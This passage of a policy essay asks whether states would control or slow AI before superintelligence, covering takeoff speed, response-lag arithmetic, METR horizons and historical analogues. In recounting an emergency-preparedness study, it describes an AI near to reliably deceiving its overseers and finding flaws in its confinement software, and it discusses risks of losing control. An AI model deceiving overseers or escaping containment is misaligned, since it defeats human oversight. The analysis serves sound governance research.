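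The West Point reasoning also applies only to a country that stops by itself, because an agreement that also bound China would not give China the lead. The usual reply is that nobody could verify such an agreement. Tomasik quotes McGinnis, who thought international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. Miller made the same point with an imaginary speech, which he posted in the discussion under the forum version of Tomasik's essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In the speech, an American president gives up on mutual monitoring because China's whole programme consists of twenty software engineers, and either side could show inspectors a fake project while the real one continued in secret.

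Twenty engineers would be very hard to find, but a giant data centre is much easier. The rivalry argument is therefore weaker on this point than when Miller wrote, though better algorithms could strengthen it again.

Tomasik saw the same incentives in nanotechnology. He cited Jürgen Altmann's estimate that defence received about $460 million, or roughly 30 per cent, of the $1.554 billion the US government spent on its nanotechnology programme in 2008. Some people wanted the United States to press ahead and keep a monopoly. Altmann doubted that anyone could contain the technology that way and preferred an arms-control agreement with inspections at any time and place.

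### Disbelief, lobbying and money

Even without a rival, a government might have little interest in slowing AI down, because many officials don't believe in the danger. In a 2010 forum thread, *Is independent AI research likely to continue to be legal?*, several people doubted that anyone would outlaw AI research, because legislators seldom pass laws against harms that haven't happened yet. Others cited laws on witchcraft and on labelling genetically modified food. These are fair counterexamples, but in both cases much of the public was already frightened or suspicious.

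MIRI says that whether government involvement would improve the situation depends on how governments get involved and how soon. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes misplaced trust on both sides. Policymakers in Washington often told MIRI's staff that the companies had their AIs under control, while people in the industry often told them that regulation would solve the problem. The head of Google, for instance, called the risk of human extinction "pretty high" but argued that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally against it. An adviser on AI policy told MIRI in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, didn't seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

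MIRI campaigns for a halt, and its impressions come from its own meetings, not a survey. They also predate the hacking incidents of 2026, but those incidents have not convinced every important leader that AI is dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that Trump calls AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and calls the warnings about it a "hoax". A leader who believes AI is powerful but not dangerous would want to have it and see no reason to slow it down.

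Companies can reinforce this view. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order setting up a 90-day government review of powerful models before release. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. The order he signed in June asked for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The callers could appeal to the fear of China without mentioning profits, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a government's reluctance comes from lobbying and how much from rivalry.

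Economic dependence on AI also makes restraint harder. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by Futurism, attributed about 38 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, though not all economists accept the figure. If it is roughly right, an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would, by a crude calculation, grow by only about 1.2 per cent without that spending. The actual loss would be smaller because some of the money would go elsewhere, but few governments would choose it before an election.

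A state could also acquire a direct stake in the industry's profits. In June 2026 Trump expressed interest in partial public ownership of AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Public shares would give officials more say over the companies, but would also cost the treasury money whenever a safety rule delayed a product.

### Control and slowing are separate questions

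People who make the national-security argument predict that states will take control, while those who make the rivalry argument predict that states won't slow development. Both predictions could be right, since a state may want control in order to build AI first. Fear of a rival gives it a reason both to take control and to keep development moving quickly.

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios that roughly match the four combinations. The table lists each scenario and what would have to be true for it to happen.

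| | Development slows | Development does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| **State takes control** | *Off Switch and Halt*: the main powers come to fear the technology itself, and can check that the others have stopped | *US National Project*: leaders see AI as a decisive weapon, believe they can control it and think they can stay ahead |
| **State does not take control** | *Threat of Sabotage*: rivals can see each other's projects and can disrupt them before either gains a decisive lead | *Light-Touch*: officials don't believe in superintelligence, or companies persuade them to stay out, until it is too late to matter |

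The Off Switch is the legal and technical machinery for stopping dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and the Halt is its use, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher prefer this scenario but concede that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, so they ask governments to build the switch first. That doesn't require everyone to agree about the danger. States have better incentives to build the switch than to use it, because even a government that only worries about terrorists or stolen models might want much of the same machinery, such as a register of chip locations.

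In Aschenbrenner's National Project scenario, the US government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development everywhere else. To succeed, the United States has to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war with a frightened China, and turn an advantage in AI into one that nuclear weapons can't cancel. The AI also has to do what its makers want. But to start the project, leaders only have to believe it might succeed, and the cost probably wouldn't stop them. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about half a per cent of national output in their peak years.

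Threat of Sabotage fits the table least well. Governments are very active in this scenario, but against foreign projects, and they may leave their own companies alone. Each side goes slowly because it expects the other to hack or even bomb its data centres if it doesn't. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival power to see what is being developed, and governments would have to prepare their methods of sabotage in advance. Barnett and Scher are unsure whether such a balance is likely or would last. Development could also slow without government action, if present methods stop producing better systems or investors lose patience.

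Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, when they wrote. They argue that it can't last, because they find it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI affects the military balance. They may be right, but if Light-Touch lasts until the takeoff is over, governments will have missed their chance to step in, even if they would have had strong reasons to do so a year later.

Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, also rate the dangers of each scenario, based on their own judgement. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both Light-Touch and the National Project, and the risk of misuse as high under Light-Touch but low under the National Project. In their view, a state that takes over without slowing down keeps AI away from terrorists but leaves the risk of losing control high. Knowing that the government will step in doesn't settle whether a national project would be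 desirable on balance.

A state can also move from one cell to another. Barnett and Scher point out that a government that had merged all the American laboratories into one project would have fewer developers to coordinate if it later decided to stop. But by then the project would probably have alarmed China into racing, which might make development abroad harder to stop.

### A direction without a date

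Incentives can suggest which cell is more likely, and on the evidence so far they favour more state involvement and little slowing. They don't show when a state will act, and whether controls would come in time depends on that date. Tomasik wrote that the military would step in "at some point", and his argument would fit 2027 or 2040 equally well. Aschenbrenner based his dates on the growth of computing power and on historical analogies, and could not have derived them from the interests of the United States alone.

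The reasoning also treats a state as a single person who knows his own interests. A real government consists of agencies, donors, voters and a leader who may abruptly overrule any of them. One participant in the discussion of Tomasik's essay proposed another exception to his argument, that governments might overlook AI's potential until too late because it was probably nobody's job to notice. Governments are now unlikely to overlook AI in general, but they could still overlook superintelligence, because an official can take AI very seriously as a tool for spies and soldiers without ever thinking about a machine that escapes human control.

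If a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, every government has an overwhelming interest in stopping anyone from building it, including the government that is ahead. But that interest affects policy only if leaders believe in the danger. Predicting what states will do therefore requires knowing what their leaders believe, which can't be determined from incentives alone.

The order in which governments learn things may matter too. A friend of Tomasik's worried that publicity about AI arms races would make governments take AI seriously sooner, and so start a race sooner. Tomasik thought this risk was small because the basic idea was already in popular films, and he argued that governments couldn't design inspections for a technology they didn't understand. He also expected governments that thought about the problem decades ahead to see that they had time to negotiate, which would make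 them less likely to panic. He wrote that in 2013, when most AI research was public and a country lost little by waiting. Leaders who first hear about superintelligence in the middle of a race, from people who want to win it, will have much less reason to wait.

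## How the speed of takeoff decides whether a state can act in time

Controls that wait for an alarming event come in time only if L < W, where W is the window and L is the response lag:

L = noticing + understanding + deciding + obtaining authority + enforcing

States' incentives mainly affect how long they take to decide, while the speed of takeoff largely determines how much time they have to act. A government could therefore respond faster than it ever has and still be too late.

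### What sets the length of each step

How soon a government notices depends on who has the information. The first people to see an AI speeding up research will probably be employees of the company that built it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors" and that this is unlikely to be a single recognizable event. Outside testing adds further delay. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The computer runs should take about a day, but software breaks and people have to check whether the AI cheated.

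Officials understand a warning faster if they already know about the danger it describes. Without that background, a report that an AI has made its developers ten times more productive may sound like good news. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the US National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act both highlight AI that builds better AI as a concern, but these documents help only if the official who receives the warning knows about them.

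The time needed to decide depends on how many people have to agree and how much they stand to lose. A president can decide in an afternoon, but a few phone calls can change his mind just as quickly, as they did before the cancelled signing ceremony of May 2026.

Obtaining authority takes longest if the legislature has to pass a new law, which may then need detailed rules and have to survive challenges in court. An order under an existing law may need only a signature. Enforcement is quick if officials know where the machines are and who can switch them off. It may become impossible if somebody steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, because stopping the developer would no longer stop the model.

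The steps can overlap, since lawyers can draft an order while engineers are still testing, so the sum is an upper limit.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the state can still restrain AI for three doublings of capability after an alarming event. If each doubling takes T, the state's window to act is W = 3T. That window is 21 months if capability doubles every seven months, 12 months if every four months, and six weeks if every two weeks.

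Suppose also that the state needs two years to pass a statute, three months to issue an emergency order, or one week to issue an order under existing legal powers. These times include getting legal authority and enforcing it. Assume for now that noticing, understanding and deciding take no time.

| | 21-month window | 12-month window | Six-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute, two years | three months late | one year late | almost two years late |
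| Emergency order, three months | in time | in time | about seven weeks late |
| Order under existing powers, one week | in time | in time | in time |

The new statute is late even in the slowest case. It would be in time only if capability took more than eight months to double (24 months divided by three doublings). The emergency order would be in time if doubling took more than one month, and the one-week order if it took at least a little over two days.

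A government can shorten the lag by doing some of the work before the alarming event. A legislature that started on its statute a year before the event would finish just as the 12-month window closed, but nobody knows the date in advance. The legislature could instead pass a law beforehand that lets an official halt a project under stated conditions. The government would then need one week after the event rather than two years, and would be in time in all three cases.

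Even with advance authority, the state may act too late in the fastest case. Suppose officials need two weeks to notice, two to understand and two to decide. The order takes another week, for a total of seven, but the window is only six weeks. To cut the extra week, the state would also need inspectors already working inside the companies, or a rule that triggers a halt without a new decision.

The example also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If it starts at four months and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, three doublings take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months. An official who expected every doubling to take as long as the first would think the state had a year to act, five months more than it really had.

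### Where the doubling times come from

The seven-month and four-month figures are based on METR's measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time humans take. The task length at which the AI succeeds half the time is its "50% time horizon".

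In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a larger set of tasks. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The first corresponds to the seven months in the example, and the second is a little over four months. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, the window would be just under nine months. A doubling time of two weeks is roughly what four months would become if research ran ten times faster and capability kept pace, but nobody has measured one that short.

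The choice of tasks affects these numbers considerably. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older task set and 131 days on its newer one, although the AIs had not changed. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This makes it hard to check predictions such as the one in the forum post *METR Time Horizons* that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

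Time horizons measure AI performance on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, not takeoff itself. Most real jobs are messier and depend on knowledge of the workplace. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. Nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous, so three doublings may be far too many or too few.

Takeoff also depends on what causes the progress. The horizon could double every four months only because companies keep hiring more researchers and buying more chips, in which case progress would slow when they stopped. The sign of a takeoff would be doubling times that keep shrinking without extra human effort. The fall from 196 days to 89 looks a bit like this, but spending on AI grew enormously over the same years. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that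 shoots towards infinity.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI is probably speeding up AI research, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that the process can sustain itself. The main evidence for a speed-up comes from AI companies. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, reports Anthropic's claim that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

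The paper argues that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on frontier AI, and compress years of progress into months or less. It also says that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent this intelligence explosion. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark are among its authors. Company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

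In May, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He has inside knowledge of the industry, but his company sells the systems he is describing.

An economic model gives a more cautious picture. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added any researchers or chips. Their condition is, in words:

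(return to research) × (research gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate the return to research at about 1 and the capability gained from better algorithms at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore need to make AI research at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared.

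The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Roughly, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.3 per cent, and the effect would die out. AI would make research faster, but progress would still depend on people adding resources.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the data behind it are poor. In one survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at roughly four. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The same models often failed at complex debugging problems. The economists also found ample evidence that the 9 per cent is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration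 in the near future.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration need not be an explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop doesn't by itself determine how growth will proceed, since energy, data, experiments and human decisions can all limit it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that capability can't grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the "generation time", the time from one AI to the better AI it helps to build, rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, three generations would take at least three months. A state might still have less time than that to act, because one generation could bring several doublings of capability.

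To follow all this, a government would need figures that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The September paper proposes a legal duty to report several similar figures to governments. Officials could then notice an acceleration as it happened rather than months later, though the duty would not directly restrain anyone.

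### Sudden power or years of warning

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the best-known argument about takeoff speed, which took place on a blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign itself would probably go from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks or hours. At that speed, a state would have no time for any of the five steps unless it had finished most of them beforehand.

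The economist Robin Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve those same tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to stop only when it is ready to take over the world. Hanson asked what would make anyone believe such a plan could work. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who realized by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an astonished audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team never gained the kind of power UberTool plans for. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

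Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that competitors stay closer in capability when information leaks and they share standards. If AI develops like this, no project gets far ahead in secret, and a government can track the technology's progress by watching the products on the market.

Yudkowsky answered that human brains did take over the world. He thought the brain differed from Engelbart's tools largely in "recursivity", the speed at which a process's output becomes an input to it. He also mentioned a factor that other people emphasized, outside control of the competitors, which he said would depend on effective monitoring and fast enforcement, among other things.

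AI progress since 2008 has fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. It has taken years and the work of thousands of people, and several companies are close to the leader. But if AI does more and more of the research, the process becomes more like the one Yudkowsky described, so the last stage could be sudden even after years of gradual progress.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He argued for this gradual view, reasoning that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect, somebody will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. It would also be hard to miss, and the four years would leave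 enough time for the two-year statute in the worked example.

This warning would come only if AI changed the economy before it transformed AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as finding better training methods, from the "broad" ones that matter to most businesses, and suggest that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A finance ministry that relied on growth figures might therefore see nothing unusual until late in the takeoff.

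An arms race could leave states less time to act, whether takeoff is fast or slow. In 2011 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued that a fast intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many generations of technology. They contrasted this with the nuclear race, in which the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and the American monopoly ended without a conquest. A state that understood this difference would have strong reasons to race before takeoff began. A slow takeoff makes a short lead less valuable, but it gives more governments time to recognize the potential advantage and join the race.

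Shulman and Armstrong thought countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find an AI treaty harder to get. A country that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect sanctions, but one that secretly completes an intelligence explosion may be strong enough to ignore them. Inspectors would therefore have to find the violation before the explosion was complete.

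### How a slow takeoff can lengthen the lag

In the worked example, the response lag is the same however long the takeoff lasts. In practice, the lag may grow as takeoff goes on, because people come to depend on AI, its makers become richer, and the necessary hardware becomes easier to obtain.

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were developing an open-source AGI project, foresaw the problem of dependence in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They thought that Wall Street firms would not give up their AI trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs, and that the US military could not use its resources effectively without AI planning and scheduling. They also noted that Wall Street already had a powerful influence on the government. AI companies may acquire similar influence. Their revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, according to an estimate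 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and at that rate it would be 27 times as large after three years. The industry could then spend more on lobbying, and many more voters would work for it or own its shares.

Enforcement gets harder as the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system falls. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold each year, about 3,700 chips would be enough after three years. Inspectors would then have to watch many ordinary data centres instead of a few giant ones.

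A slow takeoff also gives a state time to hire engineers, learn from small accidents and negotiate with rivals, but the state benefits only if it uses that time. If it waits five years for an alarming event, a statute that would have taken two years may take four and have to cover thousands of buildings instead of a dozen.

### The "AGI Sputnik" argument

Goertzel and Pitt used these difficulties to argue that governments would probably never ban AGI, and later discussions of AI regulation have quoted their argument. It depends on what they call an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AI is possible in the short to medium term.

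Goertzel and Pitt argue that a ban before that moment would be premature because ordinary AI already brings large benefits, other countries would speed up if one country slowed down, and nobody can say exactly where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for this and reached no definitive conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt find it absurd to imagine the US government forcing people to go back from Google to the search engines of 1997 because better language processing was a step towards AGI.

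Once a "Sputnik moment" has made the value of AGI obvious, a ban comes too late, because some countries go ahead eagerly and negotiations move more slowly than the technology. The original Sputnik suggests a similar outcome. After the Soviet Union launched it in 1957, the United States founded NASA within a year and did not try to stop anyone from building rockets. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought a failed ban might be worse than none, because it would shift the work to "rogue nations".

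The argument is a version of the condition L < W. Goertzel and Pitt expect the window to be short, but they allow one exception. If the Sputnik moment proves misleading and severe technical problems delay human-level AGI, they think there might be time for treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and a ban could succeed.

Some of their premises are out of date. Giant data centres make violations easier to discover than they expected, and a limit on computing power avoids the problem of defining AGI. There may also be no single Sputnik moment if AI research becomes automated gradually and in private. Officials would then become convinced years apart, some while there was still time to act.

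The dilemma is also weaker for laws that fall short of a ban. A legislature can pass a law today that takes effect only if, say, inspectors find that an AI is doing most of a company's research. Nobody would have to give up a search engine, and the state would have its authority before the alarming event. Shulman and Armstrong expected an outright ban to need strong evidence of very high near-term risk, but a conditional power should need less, because it imposes little burden if the danger never appears. On a larger scale, a RAND study summarized in Clark's *The US's superintelligence strategy* similarly advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows how the takeoff will go.

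Such a law would still need votes from people who doubt the danger, and companies would lobby over the conditions. But legislators can more easily agree to a power they hope never to use than to a ban that hurts somebody immediately.

### A rehearsal on paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US federal government could detect an AI emergency and respond in time. It works through three scenarios, considering how officials might learn of each threat and what they could do. Officials did not act out the scenarios, so the results depend on the researchers' judgement of existing rules and institutions. The scenarios are meant as plausible illustrations, not forecasts.

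The first scenario is an intelligence explosion. A company's previous AI made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new one makes it ten times faster. Tests show that the new AI is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and can find flaws in the software that confines it. Safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the managers refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will build the same thing.

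Humans check less and less of the AI's work, partly because they no longer understand it. Within a few days to a few months, the AI is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it designed most of the security meant to contain it. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to call. National-security officials have heard of intelligence explosions but consider them less urgent than China or the misuse of AI.

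Wasil and colleagues propose that, within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government halt further development of the system, secure the model's weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. They think that over the following weeks to years, the United States would probably nationalize advanced AI development and seek a verifiable agreement with China. If an agreement proved impossible, the United States might continue alone and restrict China's access to chips and research, which would carry a significant risk of a race.

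Two days is short even compared with the six-week window in the worked example. But the two days begin only when the government detects the danger, and officials can halt the system that quickly only if they already have the power to do so and know where it is running. So most of the delay would probably come before the two days begin.

Wasil and colleagues found gaps that support this. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the results of safety tests, but a developer that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal test didn't have to tell anyone. If a junior official heard about it anyway, he might not know whom to inform, and a senior official might not see why faster research was a security threat. Even if the warning reached the top, the government had hardly any prepared plans to follow.

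They recommended regular interviews with company researchers, a hotline with trained staff, government auditors inside the companies, and an office for AI emergencies. The government should also decide in advance which events would trigger a response, and hold drills. These measures would shorten the lag without stopping any AI project beforehand.

Some of the gaps widened in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order and with it the reporting rules. After the incidents of 2026, officials began to consider new rules. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that a timely process for reporting incidents was a central priority and that his group was considering making it compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Under its charter, the group is also to look for ways to strengthen the federal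 response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That could shorten the lag without waiting for Congress, if the existing authorities are strong enough.

The group has 120 days to make its recommendations, almost three times the six-week window. The proposed duty may also miss the danger in the first scenario. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the duty would cover security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. A company whose research suddenly ran ten times faster might have none of these to report.

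## How states treated earlier dangerous technologies

The American record gives some idea of how fast a real government moves, which a paper rehearsal can't show. Four technologies that scientists or officials considered dangerous ended up under very different rules. Congress made nuclear energy a state monopoly. The government regulated recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, only for scientists who took its money. It controlled exports of strong encryption for decades and then dropped most of the controls. Congress passed a strict law on dangerous pathogens within months of a deadly attack.

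### Nuclear energy

German chemists reported the splitting of the uranium atom in January 1939. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that this might lead to a bomb, and in October Roosevelt set up a small advisory committee on uranium. The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, and in August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

During those years the government controlled the technology without a specific law for it. It paid for the research, hired the researchers and kept the results secret under wartime powers. Passing a permanent law then took nearly a year, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, partly because Congress rejected an early version that gave the army too much power. President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from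 the Manhattan Project the following January, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of any other material that the Commission decided could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. Private owners got compensation, but after 60 days they could not keep the material without permission. The Act revoked patents to the extent that they covered producing such material or using it in weapons, and it required inventors to report new discoveries of this kind. Anyone who passed on secret data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

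The Commission also owned every production plant, except research facilities it judged unable to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Unlike Hibbard's threshold of a fixed number of operations per second, this rule didn't become outdated when the machinery improved, because Congress described the dangerous result and let experts decide which plants could produce it. Such a rule would be harder to write for AI, because physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing a dangerous AI needs.

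None of this slowed the development of nuclear weapons. The same Act required the Commission to produce fissionable material and authorized it to build bombs with the President's consent, given at least once a year. This is a clear example of a state taking full control of a technology in order to have more of it.

The US government's nuclear monopoly was complete at home but quickly failed abroad. Some American policymakers had expected to keep the bomb to themselves indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, as Vermeer (2024) notes in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. There was less reason for extreme secrecy after a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953, according to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*. A new law in August 1954 promoted peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Fenton, 2023, *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*).

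Nuclear weapons then spread more slowly than people had feared. President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. Ten is a good result for a weapon whose owners can deter one another, but it would be a terrible one for a technology that nobody can safely be allowed to have.

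### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to object to an experiment. Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack worried that the virus's genes might get into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The story comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who had to deal with the consequences as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

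In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences, in a letter that *Science* published, to consider the risks of recombinant DNA research. On 26 July 1974 the journal printed an open letter in which Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume work with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The NIH issued these precautions as guidelines in June 1976.

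Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that the guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the scientists they paid, so the guidelines worked rather like a licence for university laboratories with grants. Companies without grants could choose whether to comply, and most did.

Many people wanted stricter controls than the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. On the day the NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about banning all such research, including the work at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015). In Congress, proposals ranged from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. A federal law at first seemed imminent, according to North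 Dakota State University's *The Recombinant DNA Debate*. Two major bills got through their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A much weaker bill of January 1980 would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress didn't act on it.

By 1978 no accident had happened, the danger looked smaller, and officials considered the original guidelines needlessly strict. A new version in December 1978 included a procedure for changing the guidelines, which the NIH used repeatedly. In July 1981 it exempted research with the laboratory bacterium that about 80 per cent of studies used. Two scientists proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

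A supporter of early controls can point out that these rules arrived before any accident and that the government relaxed them when they proved unnecessary. A sceptic can reply that the alarm was mostly false, and that a 1977 statute might have been much harder to undo. The case doesn't show how well the guidelines would have worked against a real danger, since a company without a grant could legally have ignored them.

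Gene editing is a more discouraging case. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, despite public warnings from scientists and his own country's regulations. Vermeer writes that other researchers had known about his work and did not stop him. A court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the children had been born.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A programmer can lengthen a key from 40 bits to 56 in an afternoon, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

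The American government had legal authority over encryption exports before there was much to control. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside the armed forces and the intelligence services wanted encryption, and the law treated it as a munition. Then academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without exchanging a key beforehand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. It then warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break the rules on arms exports. Newspapers portrayed this as harassment, and Congress held hearings.

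In 1979 the NSA tried talking to the scientists instead. According to Vermeer, the two sides agreed that some research needed a security review and that the review should have limits. The agreement broke down as banks, online shops and hospitals came to need encryption and software companies wanted to sell it abroad.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government loosened its limits on encryption exports. The government generally allowed exports with 40-bit keys. In late 1996 it allowed 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to develop, within two years, a system that would let the authorities recover the key. In 1998 it dropped that condition. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to private customers in all but seven countries, and it issued the rules in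 January 2000. Like Hibbard's limit on speed, the US limit on key length went out of date, even though officials kept raising it.

Courts had meanwhile begun to question the controls. The State Department refused to let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a diskette of encryption code, but it allowed the export of a book containing the same code. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion in September to rehear the case, and in February 2000 the Department of Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his code under the new rules.

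The administration relaxed the controls under pressure from both the courts and Congress, before either had finally struck them down. A House bill to relax them had 258 co-sponsors, well over half the members, but never became law. *Encryption Technology*, another report by the Congressional Research Service, found that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, though privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

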